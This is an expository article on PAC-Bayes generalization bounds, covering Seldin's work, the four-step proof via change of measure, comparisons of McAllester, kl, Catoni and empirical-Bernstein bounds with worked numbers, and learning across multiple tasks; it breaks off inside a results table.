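# PAC-Bayes bounds: Seldin's analysis and guarantees for learning across many tasks

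## What does a PAC-Bayes bound promise?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a mathematical guarantee that a learned predictor's average error on new data is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty. The guarantee holds with a probability that the user picks in advance, say 95%. The penalty grows with the distance between the learner's final choice and a starting distribution fixed before the data came in. "PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984, and "Bayes" refers to the priors and posteriors borrowed from Bayesian statistics. The first such bounds date from the late 1990s. Yevgeny Seldin, who teaches machine learning at the University of Copenhagen, has since extended them to clustering, dependent data and voting ensembles, and other researchers have extended them to learning across many tasks.

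### The trouble with picking a winner

*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) introduces the subject with a club that must send one archer to a competition. The club lets every candidate shoot once and sends whoever shot best. If each poor archer has a 1% chance of hitting the bullseye by luck, 300 of them will produce at least one bullseye with probability 95%, and the club may well send the wrong person. Similarly, when we choose among many prediction rules by their results on the training data, the rule with the best results looks better than it is at predicting unseen cases.

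A prediction rule chosen to fit a sample can have a much lower error on that sample than on the whole population. Suppose a learner sees m students drawn at random from a population of 2m and wants to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If the learner may choose among all possible assignments of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, one of them fits the sample perfectly. It does no better than a coin flip on the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the population. So its error is zero on the sample and at least a quarter on a random student.

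A task is an unknown probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label. The learner receives a sample of m pairs drawn independently from this distribution ("i.i.d."). A hypothesis h is a prediction rule the learner could choose, and a loss between 0 and 1 scores each of its predictions. In classification, the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The expected loss L(h) is the average loss on new data from the task's distribution, and the empirical loss L̂(h) is the average on the sample. The learner wants a low L(h) but can compute only L̂(h). The i.i.d. assumption matters because new cases must come from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin's example of a failure is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

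For a single hypothesis fixed before the sample arrives there is no selection, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, settles the matter. With probability at least 1−δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Here δ, which the user sets, is the probability of drawing a misleading sample, and 1−δ is the confidence level. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039. If the learner instead picks the best of M hypotheses, any of them could fit the sample well by luck, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). For a million hypotheses the term is 0.092, which is still small. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. But a neural network has real-valued weights, so M is infinite and this argument gives no finite bound. PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with a quantity that can be finite even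 for infinite classes.

### Priors, posteriors and the distance between them

The replacement requires the learner to return a probability distribution ρ over hypotheses, called the posterior, instead of a single hypothesis. The posterior may depend on the sample in any way. The corresponding predictor is a randomized classifier (or Gibbs classifier), which draws a new hypothesis from ρ for every prediction. L(ρ) and L̂(ρ) denote its expected and empirical loss, which are the averages of L(h) and L̂(h) when h is drawn from ρ. The prior π is also a distribution over hypotheses, but the learner must fix it without looking at the sample.

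The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far the learner has moved from one to the other. For a finite or countable set of hypotheses,

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln(ρ(h)/π(h)).

If three hypotheses have prior weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a posterior equal to the prior has a KL divergence of zero. Moving all the weight to the first hypothesis gives a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. Moving it all to the second gives ln 4, about 1.39, because that hypothesis had less prior weight. Splitting the weight evenly between the second and third gives ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2, or about 0.69. If a hypothesis had no prior weight, any posterior that used it would have an infinite divergence. The divergence does not depend on how the hypotheses are written down. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that applying the same invertible change of variables to both distributions leaves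 a PAC-Bayes bound unchanged.

### The bound, term by term

The simplest PAC-Bayes bound in common use is the following. Fix a prior π and a δ. Then with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, for all posteriors ρ at once,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, calls it McAllester's bound, after David McAllester, who proved the first version with slightly larger constants. Seldin derives it by loosening a tighter inequality, and its proof takes only a few lines with the right tool.

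The left side is what the user wants to know but cannot observe. The learner can compute everything on the right from the training sample, without separate test data. The first term is smaller when the learner fits the data better. Under the root, KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the learner moved from π to ρ to fit the data, and ln(2√m/δ) grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only 4.6 to the numerator. If the divergence stays fixed, the 2m in the denominator makes the penalty shrink like 1/√m.

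Much of the bound's practical value comes from its holding for all posteriors at once. On a good sample, the bound holds for every posterior ρ, so the learner can try thousands of them, compute the right side for each, and keep the one with the smallest value without weakening the guarantee. This is why people use such bounds as training objectives as well as certificates. The guarantee no longer applies, however, if the learner adjusts the prior π after looking at the sample.

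Two extreme choices of ρ show how the KL term affects the bound. If ρ = π, the learner has ignored the sample and the KL term vanishes. The bound is then close to the guarantee for a single hypothesis fixed in advance, except that ln(2√m/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this raises the penalty from 0.039 to 0.060. At the other extreme, ρ puts all its weight on a single hypothesis h. Then KL(ρ‖π) = ln(1/π(h)), which grows as the prior weight on h shrinks. With equal prior weights on M hypotheses, this is ln M, the same term as in the standard bound for picking the best of M. In a continuous class, though, the prior gives every single hypothesis probability zero, so the KL term is infinite. The posterior therefore has to spread over many hypotheses, which is why the theory uses randomized classifiers.

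Spreading out also saves money in finite classes. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln(1/π(h)) − H(ρ), where H(ρ) = Σ ρ(h) ln(1/ρ(h)).

The first sum is the average complexity of the hypotheses in use, with ln(1/π(h)) as the complexity of h. H(ρ) is the entropy of the posterior, which is zero when all the weight is on one hypothesis and largest when the weight is even. If the second and third of the three hypotheses in the earlier example have the same empirical loss, putting all the weight on the second gives a KL divergence of 1.39. Splitting the weight evenly between them leaves the average complexity and the empirical loss unchanged, but the entropy reduces the divergence by 0.69. The effect is larger in larger classes. If a million hypotheses have equal prior weight and a thousand of them tie for the lowest empirical loss, choosing one gives a divergence of 13.8,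 while spreading the weight evenly over all thousand gives 6.9. With 1,000 examples, this lowers the penalty from 0.102 to 0.084. Seldin explains that the learner should avoid selection where the data give no reason for it. Preferring one of two hypotheses with the same empirical loss adds a risk of error without improving the fit.

A PAC-Bayes bound can be true but useless. With 1,000 examples, a KL divergence of 100 gives a penalty of 0.23, and a divergence of about 2,000 gives a penalty of 1. The bound is then vacuous, because it only guarantees an error rate of at most 100%. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best bounds for large neural networks are now non-vacuous but still significantly weaker than an ordinary estimate from held-out test data. A PAC-Bayes bound also applies to the average error rate over draws from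 ρ, so a single draw may do worse.

### How it differs from Bayesian inference and from VC theory

In Bayesian inference, the prior expresses how plausible each hypothesis is before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data), and the conclusions are only as good as the prior and the model. A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't require anyone to believe the prior. If a badly chosen prior π gives little weight to the hypotheses that turn out to work, the divergence is large and the bound is loose, but it is still valid. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, McAllester (2003) stresses that the prior can include domain knowledge and that the guarantee holds whether or not that knowledge is right. Guedj also treats the prior as a way to structure the set of predictors, for instance by favouring sparse ones, even when there is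 no domain knowledge to include.

The guarantee is frequentist. The probability 1−δ refers to the draw of the sample and is not a degree of belief about the one sample at hand. If many learners each drew their own sample, on average at most a fraction δ of them would get one for which the inequality fails.

The posterior also need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound holds for every ρ, including the Bayes posterior, so it can certify Bayesian methods, but the ρ that minimises the bound is typically a different distribution. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes posteriors obtained by optimising a bound from those obtained by Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) gives a case where the two coincide. It takes the loss to be the negative logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gives to the correct label. Minimising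 a closely related PAC-Bayes bound means weighting each hypothesis by its prior times e to the power −m·L̂(h), and for this loss that factor is the likelihood, so the best posterior is the Bayes posterior. This result requires the loss to be bounded, which the log loss in general is not. The two posteriors can't be expected to coincide for the plain error rate, where the Bayes posterior doesn't account for which mistakes the user minds.

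VC theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, handles infinite classes differently. It measures the richness of the whole class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and applies a penalty for that richness whatever the learner ends up choosing. Seldin compares it to an all-you-can-eat buffet where the guests pay at the entrance. Under a PAC-Bayes bound they pay at the exit for the dishes they took, and a guest who took nothing (ρ = π) pays nothing. A VC bound has the advantage that it needs no prior and covers each individual hypothesis in the class. A PAC-Bayes bound covers a randomized classifier, and its penalty is low only if the prior happened to put weight near the hypotheses that the data favour. Getting a deterministic predictor from ρ takes a further step, such as letting the hypotheses vote with weights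 given by ρ.

### Where the bounds came from

Research on PAC-Bayes bounds began with Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). Shawe-Taylor's slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe it as the first formal link between Bayesian evidence and performance on new data. Its bound depended on the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of hypotheses consistent with the sample. A year later, McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) gave one theorem for picking a single rule from a countable class and another for drawing a rule at random from a subset of the class, with the prior rescaled to that subset. The journal version (1999) offered these results as an alternative to the VC dimension. A 1999 conference paper extended the results to arbitrary posteriors, and the 2003 article gave a shorter proof that McAllester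 credits to a suggestion by Robert Schapire.

Seldin came to the subject from information theory, with a doctorate under Naftali Tishby at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Between 2008 and 2010 the two published PAC-Bayes bounds for co-clustering (grouping the rows and columns of a table together). In October 2009 Seldin moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and work there with François Laviolette, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, John Shawe-Taylor and Peter Auer extended the bounds to data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones. This work was aimed at algorithms that learn by trying out actions. Later papers, many with colleagues in Copenhagen, dealt with losses of low variance (2013 and 2022), weighted majority votes (2020 and 2021) and a way to update the prior in stages without giving up any of the data (2024).

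### More than one task

The discussion so far has assumed one task and one sample. Several kinds of learning involve n tasks, each with its own distribution and sample, and the literature sometimes uses their names interchangeably. In multi-task learning, the learner has samples from all n tasks and aims for a low average loss on those same tasks. In transfer learning, it uses what it learned on earlier tasks to do better on a new one. In lifelong learning, or meta-learning, it uses the observed tasks to construct a prior or a learning procedure for future tasks. In continual learning, the tasks arrive one after another, and the learner must learn each new one without forgetting the earlier ones.

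Experience from other tasks naturally goes into the prior. If past tasks show where good hypotheses tend to lie, a prior concentrated there will be close to the next task's posterior, and the KL term will be small even when the new sample is small. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (posted in 2019), by Jonathan Baxter, gives a Bayesian argument that sampling several tasks helps most when the learner knows little about the true prior and a few parameters suffice to describe it. A PAC-Bayes guarantee for such a learner has to account for its use of data to choose both the prior and the posterior.

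## How is such a bound proved?

The proof of a PAC-Bayes bound has four steps, and proofs of the guarantees for learning across many tasks use them twice. The proof starts with a function f(h,S) that is large when the sample S is misleading about the hypothesis h, such as a multiple of the gap between L(h) and L̂(h). If the average of f under the posterior ρ is small, then L(ρ) and L̂(ρ) must be close. This average is hard to bound directly because the learner chooses ρ after seeing S, so the proof replaces it with an average under the prior π, which is chosen independently of S. Below, E_ρ and E_π are averages over hypotheses drawn from ρ and π, E_S is the average over all samples the learner might have drawn, and exp(x) is e^x.

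### From the posterior to the prior

Step 1 is the change of measure inequality. For any function f and any distributions ρ and π,

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(f(h))].

To prove it for a countable class, move the divergence to the left and write out both terms:

E_ρ[f(h)] − KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln( exp(f(h)) · π(h)/ρ(h) ).

The right side is an average of logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. Inside that average ρ(h) cancels, so the right side is at most ln Σ π(h) exp(f(h)), the last term of the inequality. For continuous classes, densities and integrals replace weights and sums.

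If the three hypotheses again have prior weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and f equals 0, 1 and 2 on them, then ln E_π[exp(f)] is 1.11. For a posterior with all its weight on the third hypothesis, the average of f is 2 and the right side is 1.39 + 1.11, or about 2.49. With posterior weights of 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61, both sides equal 1.45. These weights are proportional to π(h)·exp(f(h)), so they form a Gibbs distribution. Alquier, who credits the general form of the inequality to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, shows that the gap between the two sides equals the KL divergence from ρ to this Gibbs distribution, so the two sides are equal only when ρ is the Gibbs distribution.

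The proof has not yet used any probability over samples. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) emphasise in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* that the inequality is deterministic, meaning that it holds for every ρ and every sample.

### One random number

Now let f depend on the sample as well. On the right side, the sample affects only one quantity besides the learner's choice of ρ:

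Z(S) = E_π[exp(f(h,S))].

Step 2 applies Markov's inequality to Z. A non-negative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, since otherwise the large values alone would contribute more than the whole mean. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of samples have a Z more than 20 times the mean. On the other samples, the inequality from step 1 holds for every posterior ρ with E_S[Z]/δ in place of Z.

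Step 3 swaps two averages. E_S[Z] is an average over samples of an average over hypotheses, and taking the two in the opposite order gives the same number. After the swap, the inner average concerns a single hypothesis that stays fixed while the sample varies, which is the situation that standard probability inequalities cover. The result is what Seldin calls the PAC-Bayes lemma. With probability at least 1−δ, for all ρ at once,

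E_ρ[f(h,S)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln( E_π E_S[exp(f(h,S))] / δ ).

The swap works only because π is the same for every sample. Suppose a learner instead looks at S and puts the whole prior on the hypothesis with the largest f. Setting ρ = π then makes the divergence zero, but Z becomes the largest value of exp(f) in the class. With M hypotheses, the mean of Z can be up to M times what it is for a single one, which can add up to ln M to the bound and so replace the term missing from the divergence. A prior that uses data therefore requires either keeping those data out of the bound or controlling the mean of Z in some other way.

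### Why infinite classes cause no trouble

The standard bound for the best of M hypotheses uses a union bound. Each hypothesis has its own set of misleading samples, and the proof adds up the probabilities of these sets. To keep the total at most δ, the proof assigns each hypothesis a share of δ, such as δ/M, and a smaller share means a larger penalty. In a continuous class, all but countably many hypotheses would get a share of zero and an infinite penalty.

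The PAC-Bayes bound can fail only if Z(S) is too large. Z is a weighted average over the class, so if E_S[exp(f(h,S))] is at most B for each hypothesis h, the mean of Z is also at most B, however many hypotheses there are, even infinitely many. The penalty for selecting among hypotheses appears only in KL(ρ‖π).

Alquier's example of an infinite class has hypotheses with d real-valued weights. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred at a learned point w with standard deviation s. Then

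KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ).

With ten weights, σ = 1 and w at distance 2 from the origin, a posterior as wide as the prior has a divergence of 2. Narrowing it to s = 0.1 raises the divergence to 20.1, and s = 0.01 raises it to 43.1. The divergence grows without limit as s approaches zero.

### Choosing f: the Hoeffding version

Step 4 is to pick f and bound E_S[exp(f(h,S))] for one fixed hypothesis. The obvious choice is f = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)), where λ is a positive number set in advance. Because L̂(h) is an average of m losses, exp(f) is a product of m factors, one per example. The examples are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of the means. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, limits each of these means to exp(λ²/(8m²)) when the losses lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying m of them gives exp(λ²/(8m)). Putting this into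 the PAC-Bayes lemma and dividing by λ yields, with probability at least 1−δ and for all ρ at once,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8m).

Seldin warns that the proof fails without independence, and that the average of dependent observations may not approach its expectation. In the extreme case where all m losses are copies of one fair coin flip, the empirical loss is 0 or 1 however large m is, while the expected loss is 1/2. Seldin and colleagues extend the proof to some kinds of dependence by replacing the step that uses independence with one that constrains only the mean of each observation given the earlier ones.

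The best λ is √(8m(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))), which would make the penalty √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). But this value depends on ρ, which the learner picks after λ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, λ = 206 is ideal for a divergence of 2.3 and gives a penalty of 0.051. If the learner ends up with a divergence of 100 instead, the same λ gives 0.53, where the ideal one would have given 0.23. Seldin and colleagues solve this by fixing a grid of λ values before seeing the data, each a constant multiple of the one before, and using the grid value that best suits the chosen posterior. The resulting bound is almost as tight as one with λ tuned for a single ρ.

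### Choosing f: the kl version

A different f removes λ altogether. The binary kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities p and q:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

It is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart. Take f = m·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)). For a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the number k of mistakes on the sample follows a binomial distribution. Writing p for L(h) and C(m,k) for the number of ways to choose k examples out of m, the probability of k mistakes is C(m,k)·p^k·(1−p)^(m−k). In that case

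exp(f) = (k/m)^k · (1−k/m)^(m−k) / ( p^k · (1−p)^(m−k) ).

When we multiply the two, everything that involves the unknown p cancels. This leaves C(m,k)·(k/m)^k·(1−k/m)^(m−k), the probability of getting exactly k heads in m flips of a coin that lands heads with probability k/m. This probability is at most 1, and k can take m+1 values, so E_S[exp(f)] is at most m+1.

This is wasteful, because most of these probabilities are far below 1. With 1,000 flips of a fair coin, for example, exactly 500 heads come up only 2.5% of the time. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer (2004) estimated the terms with Stirling's formula for factorials and lowered the limit to 2√m. For 1,000 examples, the sum is about 40, Maurer's limit is 63, and the simple argument's limit is 1,001. Maurer also extended the result to losses anywhere between 0 and 1 by showing that replacing each loss with a coin flip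 of the same mean never lowers the average of a convex function such as exp(f).

One more use of Jensen's inequality finishes the proof. Since kl is convex, kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) is at most the average of kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) under ρ. So with probability at least 1−δ, for all ρ at once,

kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, which Seldin credits to Matthias Seeger in 2002, with a constant improved by Maurer. It bounds L(ρ) only implicitly, but a computer can find the largest L(ρ) that satisfies it by bisection. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p−q)², turns it into the explicit but somewhat looser square-root bound of the previous section.

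The term ln(2√m) is hard to remove. Maurer proved that for the 0–1 loss, E_S[exp(f)] is at least √m unless the hypothesis is always right or always wrong, so a better calculation in step 4 could not help much. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step of the proof and concludes that removing the √m, if possible, would take a completely different approach. Such an approach exists for a single hypothesis, where Seldin gives a kl bound with ln(1/δ) alone. However, its proof does not use the average of exp(f), so it can't be combined with the change of measure.

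### A worked example with 1,000 hypotheses

Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior weights, 1,000 examples, and δ = 0.05. With f = m·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), the mean of Z is at most 63.25. So with probability at least 95%, Z is at most 63.25/0.05 = 1,265.

Suppose the learner puts all its weight on one hypothesis. That hypothesis contributes exp(f)/1,000 to Z, so if Z is at most 1,265, then exp(f) is at most 1,265,000 and f is at most 14.05. The general inequality gives the same bound on f, because KL(ρ‖π) = ln 1,000 = 6.91 and ln 1,265 = 7.14 add up to 14.05. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap between expected and empirical loss is then at most 0.084.

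Suppose that 100 hypotheses are equally good on the sample and the learner spreads its weight evenly over them. The divergence falls to ln 10, or 2.30, the limit on the average f falls to 9.45, and the gap is at most 0.069. The reason is easiest to see when all 100 hypotheses have the same f. Together they contribute exp(f)/10 to Z, a hundred times as much as one would, so they can't all look far better than they are without affecting Z much, although a single hypothesis can.

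A union bound gives no such reduction. Seldin's version for randomized classifiers replaces the divergence with the average of ln(1/π(h)) under ρ, which is 6.91 whether the learner uses one hypothesis or 100. It has no ln(2√m) term, so its limit is 9.90 in both cases. The PAC-Bayes-kl limit is higher for the single hypothesis (14.05) and slightly lower for the 100 (9.45). With equal prior weights, spreading the posterior evenly over K hypotheses reduces the divergence by ln K, which exceeds ln(2√m) only when K is greater than 2√m, which is 63 here. In a finite class, the change of measure therefore gives a tighter final bound than the union bound only if the posterior is spread widely enough, although Seldin calls it the tighter of the two.

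### What later work changes

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) turn the proof into a template in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*. A researcher picks any convex function f of the expected and empirical loss, then bounds the average of exp(f) over samples and prior. Choosing f = 2m(L − L̂)² gives a bound of McAllester's type, and f = m·kl gives Seeger's. They point out that the usual requirements of a fixed prior, independent data and bounded losses are needed only to bound that average. Without one of them, steps 1 and 2 still hold, but the researcher must find a new bound on the mean of Z.

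This can constrain f when losses are unbounded. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model under Gaussian design* (2026) uses the same combination of Jensen's and Markov's inequalities to study a model of count data. When the average of exp(f) can be controlled only if f is a small multiple of the quantity of interest, choosing the multiple means trading off this average against the divergence term.

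Researchers are also still revising step 1. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) derives versions of it that measure the distance between posterior and prior with divergences other than KL. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds improve on an earlier result of the same kind.

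## Which bound is tightest, and when?

Different choices of f in the proof give different bounds, and which is tightest depends mainly on the loss. When the loss counts mistakes as 0 or 1, PAC-Bayes-kl is hard to improve on. When the loss varies little from one example to the next, bounds that use its variance can have a much smaller penalty. Alquier recalls often having to reject conference papers that re-proved known bounds or proposed weaker ones.

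### Counting mistakes

Suppose that a randomized classifier makes 2% mistakes on m = 10,000 training examples, that KL(ρ‖π) is 50 and that δ is 0.05. Several bounds share the quantity

C = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

which is 0.00583 here. They all assume i.i.d. data, a prior fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1.

McAllester's bound, L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √(C/2), limits the expected loss to 0.074. Its penalty of 0.054 would be the same for a classifier that made mistakes 50% of the time. The simple formula makes it easy to see how the guarantee depends on m and the divergence, but the bound is much looser than necessary when the empirical loss is low.

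PAC-Bayes-kl, kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ C, gives 0.039. Its penalty of 0.019 is about a third of McAllester's because rare events fluctuate less. A coin that lands heads 7.4% of the time is much less likely to show only 2% heads in 10,000 flips than a coin with a 55.4% chance of heads is to show 50%. The binary kl accounts for this difference, which is lost when Pinsker's inequality is applied.

A sharper version of Pinsker's inequality keeps most of the advantage in an explicit formula. For p < q, kl(p‖q) is at least (q−p)²/(2q), so L(ρ) − L̂(ρ) ≤ √(2L(ρ)C). Solving this for L(ρ) gives

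L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + C + √(2L̂(ρ)C + C²),

which is 0.042 in the example. Splitting the root into two gives the more common "refined Pinsker" form,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √(2L̂(ρ)C) + 2C,

which is 0.047.

### The fast rate

In the refined form, if the divergence stays fixed as data accumulate, C shrinks like 1/m, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. The term √(2L̂(ρ)C) therefore shrinks like 1/√m, but it vanishes if the classifier makes no mistakes on the sample. The remaining penalty then shrinks like 1/m, which is called a fast rate.

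With no mistakes, a divergence of 50 and 10,000 examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 0.0058 and McAllester's bound is 0.054. With 40,000 examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound falls to a quarter (0.0015), while McAllester's only halves (0.027). With 2% mistakes, the same increase in data lowers the PAC-Bayes-kl penalty from 0.019 to 0.0086, a factor of 2.2. At that error rate, most of its advantage over McAllester's bound comes from the small factor √(2L̂(ρ)), and little comes from a faster rate.

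Wu and Seldin (2022) point out in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* that an empirical loss near zero is often unattainable. Later research has therefore sought fast rates when the variance of the loss is low, even if the loss itself is not.

### A bound that is easy to minimise

PAC-Bayes-kl is good for certifying a posterior but awkward for finding one, because the resulting limit on L(ρ) is not convex in ρ. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, loosened it to get a form that is easier to minimise. They started from L(ρ) − L̂(ρ) ≤ √(2L(ρ)C) and used the fact that √(xy) ≤ ½(λx + y/λ) for any positive λ. With x = L(ρ) and y = 2C, this leads to the PAC-Bayes-λ bound:

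L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ)/(1 − λ/2) + C/(λ(1 − λ/2)), for 0 < λ < 2.

The inequality holds for all ρ and all λ at once, so the learner may tune λ on the training data. A small λ puts more weight on the divergence and a large one puts more weight on the fit. For a fixed λ the right side is convex in ρ, and for a fixed ρ it is convex in λ. Each has an exact minimiser:

- for a given λ, the best posterior has ρ(h) proportional to π(h)·exp(−λm·L̂(h));
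- for a given ρ, the best trade-off is λ = 2/(1 + √(1 + 2L̂(ρ)/C)).

The algorithm starts with ρ = π and applies the two rules in turn until the bound stops falling. In the running example, the best λ is 0.53 and the bound is 0.042, the same as the explicit solution above. Since PAC-Bayes-kl holds for every posterior, the learner can then evaluate that bound at the final ρ and report 0.039 instead of 0.042.

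This procedure never raises the bound, but it can stop at a local minimum because the bound is not convex in ρ and λ together. Thiemann and colleagues constructed an example with 200 examples, δ = 0.25 and about 2.7 million hypotheses of equal prior weight. One hypothesis has an empirical loss of 0, and all the others have a loss of 0.1. The learner can leave the weight spread over the others, with almost no divergence from the prior, or move it to the hypothesis with zero loss, with a divergence of 14.8. Both choices give a bound of about 0.20, and there is a local minimum near each.

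They also proved conditions under which the procedure finds the global minimum. For a finite class with equal prior weights, it is enough that few hypotheses fall between almost as good as the best one and clearly worse. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, at most ten hypotheses may have an empirical loss between about 0.0002 and 0.092 above the lowest. This requirement is strict, and on eight public data sets from the UCI repository the theory guaranteed success only for classes of up to 23 to 160 hypotheses on average. However, in all the cases they examined, the bound was convex as a function of λ (with the best ρ for each λ), even when the conditions failed. Classifiers weighted by minimising the bound were about as accurate as a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest.

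### Catoni's bound and the limits of the template

Olivier Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), contains a bound with a trade-off parameter β that the user must fix before seeing the data:

L(ρ) ≤ [1 − exp(−βL̂(ρ) − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/m)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

Catoni's bound has ln(1/δ) where PAC-Bayes-kl has ln(2√m/δ), so it is the tighter of the two when β is chosen well. In the running example, the ideal β of 0.66 gives 0.038. A guess of 1 gives 0.040, a guess of 3 gives 0.067, and a guess of 0.1 gives 0.076, which is worse than McAllester's bound. Catoni's bound therefore works best when the user can estimate the final loss and divergence, perhaps from similar tasks. Otherwise, the user can try a grid of β values and apply a union bound over them, which loosens the result.

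Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, studied the bounds that the template yields when f is m times a convex function of the empirical and expected loss. They proved that, for given values of L̂(ρ) and the divergence, none of these bounds can be lower than Catoni's bound with the ideal β, which equals PAC-Bayes-kl without the ln(2√m) term. In the running example, then, no other convex function could lower the PAC-Bayes-kl bound of 0.039 by more than about 0.001.

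When Foong and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that PAC-Bayes-kl remains valid without the ln(2√m) term, and a year later Wu and Seldin still called this a long-standing open question. With 10,000 examples, the term hardly affects the bound. But with 30 examples, an empirical loss of 0.05, a divergence of 2 and δ = 0.1, removing it would lower the bound from 0.32 to 0.25.

### Losses that barely vary

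The limit Foong and colleagues proved applies to bounds that use only the average loss on the sample. Other bounds also use how much the loss varies. Suppose the loss can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as it might in regression, and every hypothesis in use has a loss of 0.45 on half of 10,000 examples and 0.55 on the other half. The divergence is again 50. PAC-Bayes-kl gives 0.554, because it treats the loss like a coin flip with mean 0.5, whose variance is 0.25. The actual variance is 0.0025, a hundredth of that. A user who knew in advance that the loss always lies between 0.45 and 0.55 could rescale it and get 0.505, but the data alone can't guarantee such a range.

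Seldin and colleagues had proved a bound that depends on the true variance, which users rarely know. In 2013, Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, showed how to estimate it from the sample, using the PAC-Bayes argument twice. One application bounds the average true variance by

V̄ = V̂ + (1+c)√(V̂A/(2(m−1))) + 2cA/(m−1),

where V̂ is the average empirical variance under ρ, c is a constant slightly above 1 and A is KL(ρ‖π) plus a logarithmic term. If V̄ exceeds 1/4, the largest variance possible for a loss between 0 and 1, the user takes 1/4 instead. The other application bounds the expected loss:

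L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (1+c)√((e−2)·V̄·A′/m),

where A′ is again KL(ρ‖π) plus a logarithmic term. When V̄ is very small compared with A′/m, a penalty of 2A′/m replaces the root.

With c = 1.15, the value they used, the bound in the example is 0.520. The penalty is 0.020, compared with 0.054 for PAC-Bayes-kl. Most of it comes from uncertainty about the variance, because V̄ is 0.021 while the measured variance is 0.0025. If the true variance were known, the bound would be 0.511.

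This approach gains little on the zero-one loss, because a hypothesis with expected loss L then has variance L(1−L). At a loss of 0.02 the variance is 0.0196, almost the same, and PAC-Bayes-kl already benefits from the low loss. Tolstikhin and Seldin estimate that their bound can be tighter than PAC-Bayes-kl when the variance is below about 0.7 times the empirical loss. For the classifier with 2% mistakes, their bound gives 0.050, compared with 0.039 from PAC-Bayes-kl.

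They tested both bounds on regression with absolute error as the loss. The hypotheses were linear predictors with weights in a ball of radius 0.5. The prior was uniform on that ball, and the posterior was uniform on a ball of radius 0.05 around the learned weights. The divergence is then the number of input features times ln 10, which ranges from 18 to 37 across their three UCI data sets.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Test loss | PAC-Bayes-kl | Empirical Bernstein |
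|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 11 | 0.106 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Parkinson's telemonitoring | 5,875 | 16 | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
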